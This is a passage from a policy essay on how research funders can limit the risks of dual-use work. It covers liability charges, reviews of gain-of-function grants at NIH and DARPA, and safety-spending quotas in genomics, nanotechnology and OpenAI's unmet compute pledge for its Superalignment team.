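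Charges can also be added together, so a funder could cap the total expected harm from its projects at, for example, $5 million a year. It could then support five projects with charges of $1 million each, or 50 with charges of $100,000 each. A virologist who found a safer way to answer her question would free some of this allowance for her colleagues. Sandia's model also limits total risk, but it uses expert scores that have no natural unit. Charges in dollars let a funder compare the risk of a bird flu project with that of one on cattle disease.

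Pricing lies between screening and a quota because the funder assesses each project separately and can also limit the total. But very different dangers can be charged the same amount. A one-in-90-million chance of killing 90 million people carries the same $1 million charge as a near-certainty of killing one person. A funder especially worried about catastrophes would need to charge more for them or set a separate limit for each project.

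### Unreported accidents and deliberate misuse

If an accident raises a laboratory's premium, its staff have a reason not to report it. Farquhar and colleagues propose barring insurers from raising premiums after a reported accident, or having public assessors ignore recent accidents. This would protect honest laboratories, but careless ones would pay no more than careful ones with the same equipment. The compromise is probably worthwhile, because better risk estimates depend on accident reports, and the United States has no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses.

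Insurance can also make a laboratory less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore make the laboratory pay a substantial deductible on any claim.

Misuse by outsiders is harder to insure. If a terrorist used a published result, victims would struggle to prove which laboratory was responsible. Farquhar and colleagues think the main advantage of a public charge is that a laboratory pays it in advance, so no one has to prove who caused the harm. They note that insurers already sell terrorism cover using rough models.

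Gryphon's findings suggest that a charge for accidents alone would be much too low. Someone who deliberately released a virus from a laboratory could secretly infect a member of the public, who, unlike laboratory staff, would not be under medical surveillance. Casagrande calculated that just one such act every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. But his team did not estimate how often such acts would happen, so any charge for misuse would rest on even weaker evidence than the charge for accidents.

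Researchers might also move to countries that don't impose a charge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many to stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. A funder can also apply the charge to foreign laboratories it funds. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands with money from NIH and the European Union, so NIH could have added a charge when considering his grant.

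### Interest without a market

In *Effective policy?*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) reported encouraging comments from biosafety experts about mandatory liability insurance for dual-use research and planned to approach the insurance industry. The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group where he developed the idea, published a version of it in 2015. According to a forum post, *Organization to push for mandatory liability insurance for dual-use research*, the group had a long list of policy ideas and judged none of them feasible in Britain at the time. In 2017, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that insurers had shown some interest but that no working market existed. The US government's 2026 policy relies on bans, reviews and penalties.

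Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their approach should extend to other fields with small chances of enormous harm. The 2017 article recommends insurance mainly where the danger comes from accidents rather than malice. Buterin's call for legal liability for AI developers and users partly overlaps with this approach, since a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to insure against it. But to charge each AI research project separately, an insurer or public body would need to estimate the harm that project might cause. Estimates for H5N1 could at least start from decades of laboratory records, and the resulting charges still differed by a factor of 30 million.

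## Can reviewers see the danger in a single proposal?

Screening can remove most of a funder's risk only if a few projects carry most of the danger, reviewers can recognise those projects from a written plan, and different reviewers would pick roughly the same ones. Supporters of screening assume that a handful of pandemic experiments account for much of the risk in biology, and they may well be right. More evidence exists on whether reviewers recognise danger and agree about it, mostly from the US government's attempts to screen pathogen research.

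Even good reviewers will raise many false alarms, because dangerous projects are rare. In the imaginary portfolio of 10,000 projects, ten carry nearly all the risk. If reviewers flag 80% of the dangerous projects and 2% of the harmless ones, their list will contain eight dangerous projects and about 200 harmless ones. If a second panel with the same error rates checks the list independently, it will cut the harmless projects to about four, but it will also clear one or two of the dangerous ones. A list full of harmless projects is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are incompetent, and it matters more whether the list includes the dangerous projects.

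### Planned dangers and surprises

Reviewers can easily see some dangers in advance. NIH once funded a project called "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals", and a reviewer could tell almost from the title alone that it deserved a closer look.

Other dangers surprise even the people doing the work. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control wild mice by making them infertile reported that they had produced a strain of mousepox that could kill vaccinated animals. The experiment raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A reviewer reading a pest-control plan would have had little reason to think about smallpox. Gronvall says in 虎嗅网's report that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce,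 which is why they run it.

Reviewers should therefore do best with projects that openly aim to make a pathogen more dangerous. The federal government had a panel for such projects from 2017, but it reviewed very few.

### Four reviews under the 2017 rules

NIH and the health department's other agencies were supposed to send the panel any proposal they reasonably expected to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. *Research Reviews*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists the results of the panel's four reviews.

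| Sent to the panel | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | A network of flu research centres | Funded without the work on enhanced pathogens |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Not funded |

NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the older dual-use rules. That makes 1,300 to 1,950 over the period, or roughly one panel review for every 300 to 500. The comparison is loose because some projects probably appear in several years' totals, most work on a listed agent does not enhance it, and the older rules left out SARS-like coronaviruses, which the panel could consider.

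According to the official list, the panel asked for changes to two projects and rejected the dangerous part of the other two as proposed. This contradicts Britschgi (2025), who writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel let almost all of the experiments proceed without modification. Critics of gain-of-function research usually describe the panel as a rubber stamp.

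The panel's strictness may mean that agencies referred too few projects to it. If they had referred every doubtful case, some should have turned out to be fine. Since the panel objected to something in all four, it would probably also have changed other projects just below the threshold for referral. Four cases can't prove this, and a committee can nearly always think of an improvement.

The number of referrals also understates how much screening took place. At NIH's infectious disease institute, an internal committee checks proposals on potential pandemic pathogens before the institute funds them. If a proposal seems to need the panel's review, the applicants can accept the review, submit a new proposal, or change or remove the risky work. An applicant who drops an experiment at this stage never appears in the panel's record. Nobody outside NIH knows how often this happens, so the four reviews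 could be what remained after much caution or the few cases that someone happened to notice.

### What the advisers and auditors found

In February 2022 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to assess both the 2017 framework and the older dual-use rules. NSABB (2023) concluded that the framework's definition was too narrow. An experiment could make a mild pathogen dangerous enough to cause a pandemic, but escape review because the original pathogen was not a recognised threat. The board wanted officials to review such work whatever pathogen it started from, and to end the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development.

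U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group strongly critical of this research, summarised the board's draft in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. According to the group, the board found that NIH sent few projects for closer scrutiny and that privately funded research was largely invisible to the government.

GAO reached a similar conclusion in January 2023, after examining the framework and the files of selected grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended that the health department develop a standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that determined which projects went to the panel. Without one, one official could send only likely cases and another could send every realistic possibility, and both could claim to be following the rules. The department had not adopted a standard by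 December 2025, and the 2026 policy has since replaced the framework.

Agencies in the same department have also behaved very differently. The preparedness office told GAO that it doesn't fund gain-of-function research, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. The two agencies support different kinds of work, which may explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell because the department doesn't publish how many proposals its agencies reject or change for safety reasons. It collects some of this information and sends it to the White House. FDA officials said they didn't publish theirs because nothing required them to.

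Specialists also disagree about the benefits. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that this research can be dangerous, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. A panel weighing benefits against risks could reach opposite decisions depending on which of them it invited.

GAO's own definition was broad. It covered any research that gives a microbe a new trait, or removes or strengthens an existing one, if this could increase the risk of illness or death in people. That included work on self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, meant to stop Ebola before it reaches people. The work had not made Ebola more likely to infect anyone, but GAO included it because it increased the infectivity of another microbe that can infect people. Many biologists would call this project defensive and others would call it reckless, and both groups could make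 a reasonable case from the same proposal.

### The 2025 suspensions

The dispute over NIH's 2025 suspensions is the closest thing to a public test of whether people agree on which grants are dangerous. Staff, senior officials and outside critics applied roughly the same definition to the same grants within a few months and produced very different lists.

NIH suspended 40 projects that July. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. Treatment Action Group (2025) also cited a letter in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told the White House that another 172 awards might need to be suspended. NIH later paused at least several more projects.

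OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints a post that gives NIH's explanation. The director's office had asked the infectious disease institute for every project that could meet the definition. Staff drew up that list, then shortened it to the projects they thought met it. Memoli told them to submit the full list. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Treatment Action Group, he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

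So the staff and their deputy director were partly answering different questions. Asking which projects might be dangerous produces a longer list than asking which ones are. A broad list is defensible as the first stage of a review if a second stage follows soon. But in early December 2026, about 17 months later, the projects had still not received that second review.

Officials put twelve of the tuberculosis awards on the list because they thought the work might make the bacterium resist treatment or evade detection. Treatment Action Group replies that most of the suspended studies used ordinary techniques to learn how tuberculosis already resists drugs or hides from the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Proposals are often hard to judge by their wording because "we will study drug resistance" and "we will create drug resistance" may describe very similar laboratory work.

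Critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list for the opposite reason. Britschgi reports that almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the fiercest critics, says dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accuses the officials in charge of virology of deliberately leaving them out.

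Ebright may be wrong about the motive. The officials could have believed that the virus projects didn't qualify, perhaps because researchers had already removed the riskiest experiments. But if he is right, the reviewers saw the danger and didn't report it. More training would not solve that problem, which would be a reason to have someone outside the funding agency choose which projects to examine, as the Senate's proposed board could.

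NIH was working quickly under political pressure, so the episode is poor evidence of what careful reviewers could do. But it does show that a list can be both too broad and too narrow. If both sets of critics are right, NIH stopped about 20 tuberculosis projects that posed little threat and missed dozens of dangerous virus projects.

### DARPA, NIH and EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied viruses in wildlife, asked both DARPA and NIH to fund work on bat coronaviruses. The agencies' handling of these requests is informative regardless of what caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

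In 2018 EcoHealth asked DARPA for $14.2 million for DEFUSE, a project meant to defend people against bat coronaviruses, partly by trying to vaccinate bats in their caves. DARPA declined. Some commentators have since cited the rejection as a case of a funder recognising that a project was too dangerous.

The published documents support a weaker conclusion. Marshall (2024), a letter from a US senator to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, reproduces the evaluation. The DARPA official who wrote it first gave reasons for not recommending the project, including a doubt that the vaccines would work against so many different viruses. The official raised dual-use risk only after declining the project and saying that parts of it were of great interest. The applicants had discussed risks to public health and animal safety, but the proposal "does not mention or assess" the risks of gain-of-function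 and dual-use research. Because the work might involve both, DARPA would require a plan to reduce those risks if it funded any of it. *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, a summary of the decision, adds that the plan had to cover how the team would communicate its work responsibly.

A DARPA official saw the danger in a written proposal and noticed that the applicants had failed to address it, which is good evidence that such risks can be visible in advance. But the official treated the danger as something to manage and had other reasons for saying no, so the case isn't evidence that DARPA would have stopped the work because of the danger.

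Since 2014, NIH had been funding EcoHealth's research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, during the federal pause on certain experiments, NIH staff noticed that the pause might cover some of the planned work. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal review in which members of an internal committee raised concerns but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. NIH decided that the pause did not apply and let the work continue on condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

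The health department's inspector general later audited three NIH awards to EcoHealth, together worth about $8 million. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023), which also covered GAO's audit of the same month, reported the inspector general's conclusion that NIH needed to improve its oversight of research on potential pandemic pathogens. The inspector general found that NIH learned a virus had exceeded the growth limit only from a progress report that arrived nearly two years late, and that NIH had not followed up on the missing report. EcoHealth said it had disclosed the growth earlier.

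The NIH suspended the bat virus grant in 2020 and restarted it three years later at $576,000 a year, without the experiments on hybrid coronaviruses, according to Science's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago*. In a 2024 report, the U.S. House of Representatives was still trying to settle whether the experiments met the definition of gain-of-function research, years after the results were known. Reviewers who have only a proposal to read are unlikely to agree more easily.

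Staff at both agencies spotted the possible danger but responded differently. DARPA wanted a plan before it paid for anything, whereas NIH set a sensible limit and then relied on the grantee to report crossing it. This comparison probably makes DARPA look better than it should, because DARPA was reading a new proposal that it could easily refuse, and it never had to enforce its condition. NIH had a project already under way, with staff and partners who depended on it. Still, NIH's failure had little to do with reading proposals, and a better first review would not have made the grantee report on time.

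### What reviews cost

The two bird flu projects that the panel approved with changes had passed NIH's scientific review in 2013. The federal pause stopped the experiments in October 2014, and NIH did not release money for them until 2019. Most of that delay came from the pause while officials wrote new rules, and the researchers could spend the money on other work. But a four-year delay would still matter to a scientist planning a career.

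Better evidence on delay comes from the committees that protect research participants. Green, Lowery and colleagues submitted one low-risk study to the committees responsible for 43 clinics run by the US veterans' health system, and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, and most of the revisions the committees demanded were to the wording of consent forms.

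The committees disagreed about the risk. One exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 insisted on a full one, and one refused it as too risky. These committees were experienced and regularly saw this type of study, so it would be surprising if universities did much better at judging "substantial" risks of a pandemic.

The United States has since moved most federally funded multi-site studies to a single committee. The 2026 policy also has a single panel, which should make its decisions more consistent. But each university's committee still helps decide what reaches that panel, and those committees can differ as the clinics' committees did.

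Microbiologists worry most that research won't get done. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invest in safer laboratories and better training. He fears scientists will decide that the consequences of doing a study outweigh its benefits to public health. The 2025 suspensions had already stopped some antibody research that did not directly use a pathogen.

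Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so a discovery that cut deaths by 1% would save 13,000 lives annually. If the suspended tuberculosis projects together had a one-in-100 chance of leading to such a discovery (an invented figure), a one-year delay would cause 130 deaths on average. That is eight times the yearly deaths Klotz estimated for one bird flu laboratory, but a small fraction of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Stopping harmless research therefore does serious harm if Klotz's estimate is right, but the harm is acceptable under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate if stopping that research is necessary to catch the dangerous work.

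The policy's defenders point to its protection for medical countermeasures. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work. An expert asked in Infection Control Today (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. Bhattacharya's argument is a fair answer, because under the 2017 rules the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the panel would see it.

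ASM had made a similar objection in 2025, when it told the government that the suspended research was already subject to a high level of review. That is true of the tuberculosis projects, and probably a good reason to release them. It is less convincing as a general defence of the old system, which the government's own advisers and auditors had both found vague. The critics have a stronger argument when they say the new policy is vague too.

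### How to find out

A funder could test its reviewers by giving them old proposals. The set might include projects that unexpectedly produced dangerous results, projects that everyone now agrees were risky, and a much larger number of ordinary ones. The funder would remove the names and anything written after the work began, then have several panels review the same set independently. It would learn how many of the dangerous projects each panel caught, how many harmless ones it stopped, and how often the panels agreed.

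The test would have to exclude famous cases such as H5N1, because reviewers would recognise them. It would also need a fair number of dangerous proposals, because even if a panel caught 16 out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Even that result would be far more informative than the present record of four reviews. NIH could include the 40 suspended projects to find out whether independent panels would have stopped them.

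Published audits of attestations would instead help show how many dangerous projects researchers fail to declare. If all ten dangerous projects in the imaginary portfolio came with signed statements that they were harmless, an audit of 300 random statements out of 10,000 would miss all ten about three times in four, and the funder might wrongly conclude that its researchers were reliable. An audit of 2,500 would find at least one about 94% of the time, assuming the auditors recognised it. The 2026 policy allows the panel to audit up to a quarter of negative attestations, which is just about enough, but a panel that audits only a few dozen will learn almost nothing.

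Deterred research is harder to count, because nobody keeps a record of proposals scientists decide not to write. NIH could compare the change in the number of applications on tuberculosis, flu and coronaviruses after the policy with the change in fields the policy barely affects. A fall would not show whether the missing projects were dangerous or useful, but if applications on tuberculosis fell as sharply as those on bird flu, that would suggest the policy was discouraging the wrong people.

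Some of the evidence already exists. In January 2026, GAO recommended that the health department publish how many proposals its agencies changed or refused for safety reasons, leaving out sensitive details. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about such reviews once a new policy was in place. Its preparedness office plans to have a federally funded research centre run the new panel. The office has also set up a web page for the results, which listed no reviews in early December 2026.

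## Can a funder define, count and keep a fixed share?

A portfolio quota spares a funder from having to spot the rare dangerous proposal. But staff still have to decide which grants count as protective, add them up honestly, and stop colleagues from spending the reserved money on more tempting projects. Public agencies and at least one AI company have run into each of these problems.

### Five per cent for ethics

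The Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990 with a programme to study its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, still runs the programme. According to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), Congress requires the institute to reserve at least 5% of its external research budget for ELSI. In the 2023 financial year this came to $23.53 million, which paid for research, training and shared resources.

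The category is easy to apply because few grants are ambiguous. A lawyer's study of genetic discrimination looks nothing like a sequencing project, and different people usually do the two kinds of work.

The base for the 5% is less clear. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 285s*, applies the percentage to the amounts Congress appropriates for the institute's purposes. ELSIhub counts only the budget for research outside the institute, which must have been about $471 million in 2023. A strict reader might also include the institute's own laboratories, and each extra $100 million in the base would raise the minimum by $5 million.

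Critics have long complained that the programme paid scholars to study the consequences of genetics while the geneticists carried on as before. The set-aside did not require any sequencing team to change an experiment or read the scholars' findings. It may also have helped the geneticists by reassuring the public that someone was looking after the ethics.

Defenders can reply that redirecting the science was never the programme's job. Under the law, the money is for proposals that address ethical and legal issues, and many of those issues concern what insurers, employers and doctors do with genetic information. Changing their behaviour takes new laws and professional rules, not a different way of sequencing DNA. Defenders could cite the 2008 law in which Congress barred US health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds, though it is hard to say how much the programme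 contributed to it.

This is a good answer for genetics, but it doesn't carry over well to dual-use research. A funder that reserved 5% of its money for studies of pandemic ethics could meet its target every year without changing the chance of a pandemic. To lower risk, it has to define the category by what a project is meant to achieve, which is harder to judge than its subject.

### Counting safety research in nanotechnology

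The US government used a definition of this kind for nanotechnology, which involves controlling matter at the scale of a billionth of a metre. Some particles this small can enter human cells, and some may reach the brain. Federal agencies spent about $1.3 billion on nanotechnology research in 2006 and reported that $37.7 million of it, or 3%, went to projects whose main purpose was to understand and address risks to health and the environment.

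Some senators doubted that safety was getting enough attention and asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to investigate. In their letter, which the law firm Bergeson & Campbell quotes, they complained of "a lack of transparency" about the spending.

For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors independently reviewed the 119 projects that five agencies had counted as safety research, using documents such as abstracts and grant applications. They discussed doubtful cases with agency officials, changed their minds when given good reason, and concluded that 22 of the projects were not safety research. Many of the 22 aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, for example with better water filters or sensors for toxic gas, rather than to study whether nanotechnology itself was safe.

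The errors don't seem to have been deliberate. The agencies had a separate heading for environmental improvement until officials dropped it in 2004, so they moved those projects to the closest remaining heading. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science, made 20 of the 22 errors. The auditors found none at NIH or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose missions are closer to health and safety. This suggests that quotas would work less well at general science funders, where they would matter most.

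The total also left out some real safety research. Between 2004 and 2007 the FDA carried out 15 projects on the possible health risks of nanomaterials, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. It paid for them from its operating funds, so they did not appear in the government's figure.

GAO recommended better guidance for the agencies, and the White House science office generally agreed. Four years later, GAO repeated the check with seven agencies and published the results in *Nanotechnology* (2012).

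| | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending on safety | $37.7m | $90m |
| Share of all nanotechnology research | 3% | 5% |
| Projects checked | 119 | 236 |
| Projects that did not clearly belong | 22 (18%) | 43 (18%) |
| Money in those projects | $6.5m | about $15m |

The error rate had not changed, and the agencies still had no detailed guidance. NSF officials told the auditors that they had counted projects with some relevance to safety, although the definition required safety to be the main aim. Agencies sent only their totals to the White House budget office, so nobody there could have noticed the errors. Some of the 43 were hard to classify, such as studies of new drugs in which the auditors could not tell whether the researchers were testing safety or effectiveness.

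The share also rose from 3% to 5% partly because more agencies were counted. The FDA and the consumer safety agency first appeared in the figures in 2009, and by 2010 they accounted for $7.8 million, about 15% of the increase since 2006. But more than half of the increase came from NIH and the EPA, where the first audit had found no problems, so a large part of the growth was probably real.

Some campaigners wanted a minimum share for safety research, typically a tenth of the nanotechnology budget. In 2006 that would have been $130 million, more than three times what the agencies reported. An agency ordered to triple its safety research quickly would have had a strong reason to count as many projects as it could, including water filters, as safety research. The 18% error rate arose without that pressure, so a funder with a quota would probably have a higher one.

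If a funder reserves 20% of its money for defensive work and mislabels even 18% of that, the true share is 16.4%. To break even on risk, each defensive dollar then has to remove about 5.1 times the risk that an ordinary dollar adds, instead of four times.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which researchers need in large amounts to test ideas on advanced AI.

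Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

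The team got about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, published in April 2026. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so there is little reason to doubt that the team received far less than a fifth.

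It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn there was never a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply doubled every year after that, a growth rate invented for this example. It would have a total of 1,500 units over the four years.

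| Reading of the pledge | Units in year one | Units in year four | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Many people who heard "20%" probably had the first row in mind. That reading is ruled out because the promise covered only what OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Under the last row's reading, the company could have given the problem only one of its first 100 units and still be on schedule, because the four years do not end until July 2027.

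In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years, according to NDTV. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The post gave no figure for how much the company had used so far.

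Altman's wording is much broader than the original. OpenAI did say in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, but it meant contributing to the control of superintelligent AI. In the same announcement, it said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the 20%, the company may have had to add very little.

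By August 2026 OpenAI had another large use of computing power that could count as safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of how much computing power its new monitoring uses. If every job at OpenAI carried that overhead, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of computing power, or about 17%. The company could then come close to a 20% safety target without doing any research on how to control future systems. Monitoring may well be the better use of the computing power, but it isn't what OpenAI promised in 2023.

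Nobody outside the company could enforce any version of the pledge, and the managers who had to honour it also had products to launch. Kahn's sources said the team depended on its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, to argue for its share. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. Most of the sources thought the team's access to computing power got worse after that, though one said it had been bad from the start.

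The genome institute's director has much less freedom and can go below 5% only by certifying to a committee in each house of Congress that too few proposals met the requirements. A company could copy this rule by requiring its chief executive to tell the board, or the public, whenever safety researchers receive less than their share.

### Making a share harder to evade

The easiest way for a funder to meet a quota without changing what it funds is to relabel projects, and the simplest protection against this is a published list of the projects counted. If 18% of the projects on the list don't belong there, someone who reads 20 at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one that was mislabelled. The person who classifies the projects should also not be responsible for meeting the target.

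A list doesn't help much if the category is loosely defined. Coefficient Giving's 20% target covers any metascience grant that should help biosecurity, which is close to the test NSF applied to nanotechnology. Coefficient Giving is open about its test, while NSF was not until auditors asked. But the 20% figure would be smaller if it counted only projects mainly about biosecurity, and a critic could fairly ask for both figures.

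AI companies have a good reason not to publish such lists, since their rivals would learn what they were working on. An outside auditor could read the list in private and publish only the total. OpenAI has begun to give outsiders access for related purposes. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Checking how the company divides its computing power would be a different task but would require much the same access.

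The auditor also needs a fixed denominator, meaning a rule for what total the share is measured against. The rule should stay the same from year to year, but the total should grow with the company. OpenAI instead tied its pledge to the computing power it had on one date, so the total could not grow. Counting the calculations that chips can perform would measure the share more accurately than counting the chips. If a company gave safety researchers a fifth of its chips, but those chips were old and did a third as much work as the others, the researchers would have only about 8% of its computing power.

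A stricter definition means fewer projects qualify, so a funder that must spend a fixed share by the end of the year may pay for weak ones. None of these cases shows how often this happens, but Congress evidently expected it, because the genome institute's 5% minimum lapses in any year when too few good proposals arrive.

That waiver lets the institute spend the money on ordinary genetics instead, so a director who prefers that has little reason to look for better ethics proposals. Carrying the unspent money over to the next year would remove the temptation. The funder could also spend some of it on training people to write better proposals, as the ELSI programme already does. Computing power is harder to save, because an idle chip's time is lost. A company would have to record the shortfall and make it up later, preferably by an amount that grows in proportion to its total computing supply.

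A minimum share can also become a maximum. Congress told the genome institute to spend at least 5% on ethics, and more than 30 years after the programme began, ELSIhub still describes the set-aside as 5%. The institute may pay for some related work from other budgets, and it might have spent less without the law. But once a funder meets its quota, staff who want more money for protection have to explain why the official figure is too low, and others can reply that the matter is settled.

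A funder could reduce this effect by setting a date to reconsider the share and publishing the best proposals it turned down for lack of money. If reviewers rate those proposals above the ordinary projects that were funded, the minimum is limiting protective research. If the lowest-ranked projects funded under the quota are much worse than the ordinary ones outside it, the share may be too high, unless the funder is deliberately paying extra to lower the risk of a catastrophe.

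## Can money steer research towards defence?

A funder can spend the share it promised on defensive research and still get little extra protection, because the money helps only if scientists do more defensive work than they would have done anyway and the results arrive in time. Most of the evidence on whether money has this effect comes from medicine and energy, so applying it to biosecurity takes some guesswork.

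### The price of a change of subject

NIH funds projects on topics that scientists choose, but it also invites applications on topics it has chosen itself. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He compared the scientific terms in each invitation with those in scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied. His model also accounted for competition, since a scientist may avoid a contest that many others will enter.

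Researchers' past work affected whether they applied for a grant far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having past work in the top 1% for similarity to the grant's topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

In a 2018 draft, Myers estimated that a funder would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he calls "a qualitatively small difference". The draft's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and approach. The abstract of the published version of Myers's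 paper has no dollar figure, but he still calls the switching costs large.

His figures imply an ordinary offer of about $330,000 a year. With $10 million a year, a funder could support about 30 scientists who already work on a defence, or pay seven others to shift their research slightly towards it. The first option looks much better, but the 30 specialists might have done the work anyway, since the scientists who are cheapest to recruit are often those whose plans the money changes least.

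Newcomers may also do less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues found a "pivot penalty", in which the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025), they analysed more than 25 million papers, and even the intense interest in covid-19 did not make up for the citations that scientists lost by switching to it. This suggests giving the money to people already in the field, which *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) also supports.

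Citations are a poor measure of protection, though. A careful test of a cheap respirator might get few citations and still save many lives. Myers also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

### Who moves, and for how long

Studies since 2024 disagree about how well targeted grants work. The most encouraging, *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026), compared energy scientists who won US government grants with similar scientists and found that the winners' research moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest at ARPA-E, which deliberately recruits people from outside clean energy, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls.

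Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, measured how closely scientists' papers matched the topics of a Swedish foundation's targeted calls, before and after each call. Applicants moved towards the topic more than comparable scientists who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved about as fast as funded ones. The 2023 version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, covered 21 calls between 2011 and 2018.

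One possible explanation is that writing a proposal gives applicants ideas and collaborators, and those who lose pursue the project with other money. A funder would then influence many more scientists than it pays. But the applicants may have been moving towards the topic already, in which case the call achieved little. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to know which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the energy study, because scientists who win a clean energy grant may have been more interested in the subject than those they were compared with.

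Even when funding draws scientists to a new topic, they often go back. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients. Those with grants on topics chosen by the funder changed direction more than those who had proposed their own, but both groups tended to return to their old interests when their grants ended. Myers found a similar drift back among NIH recipients after a few years.

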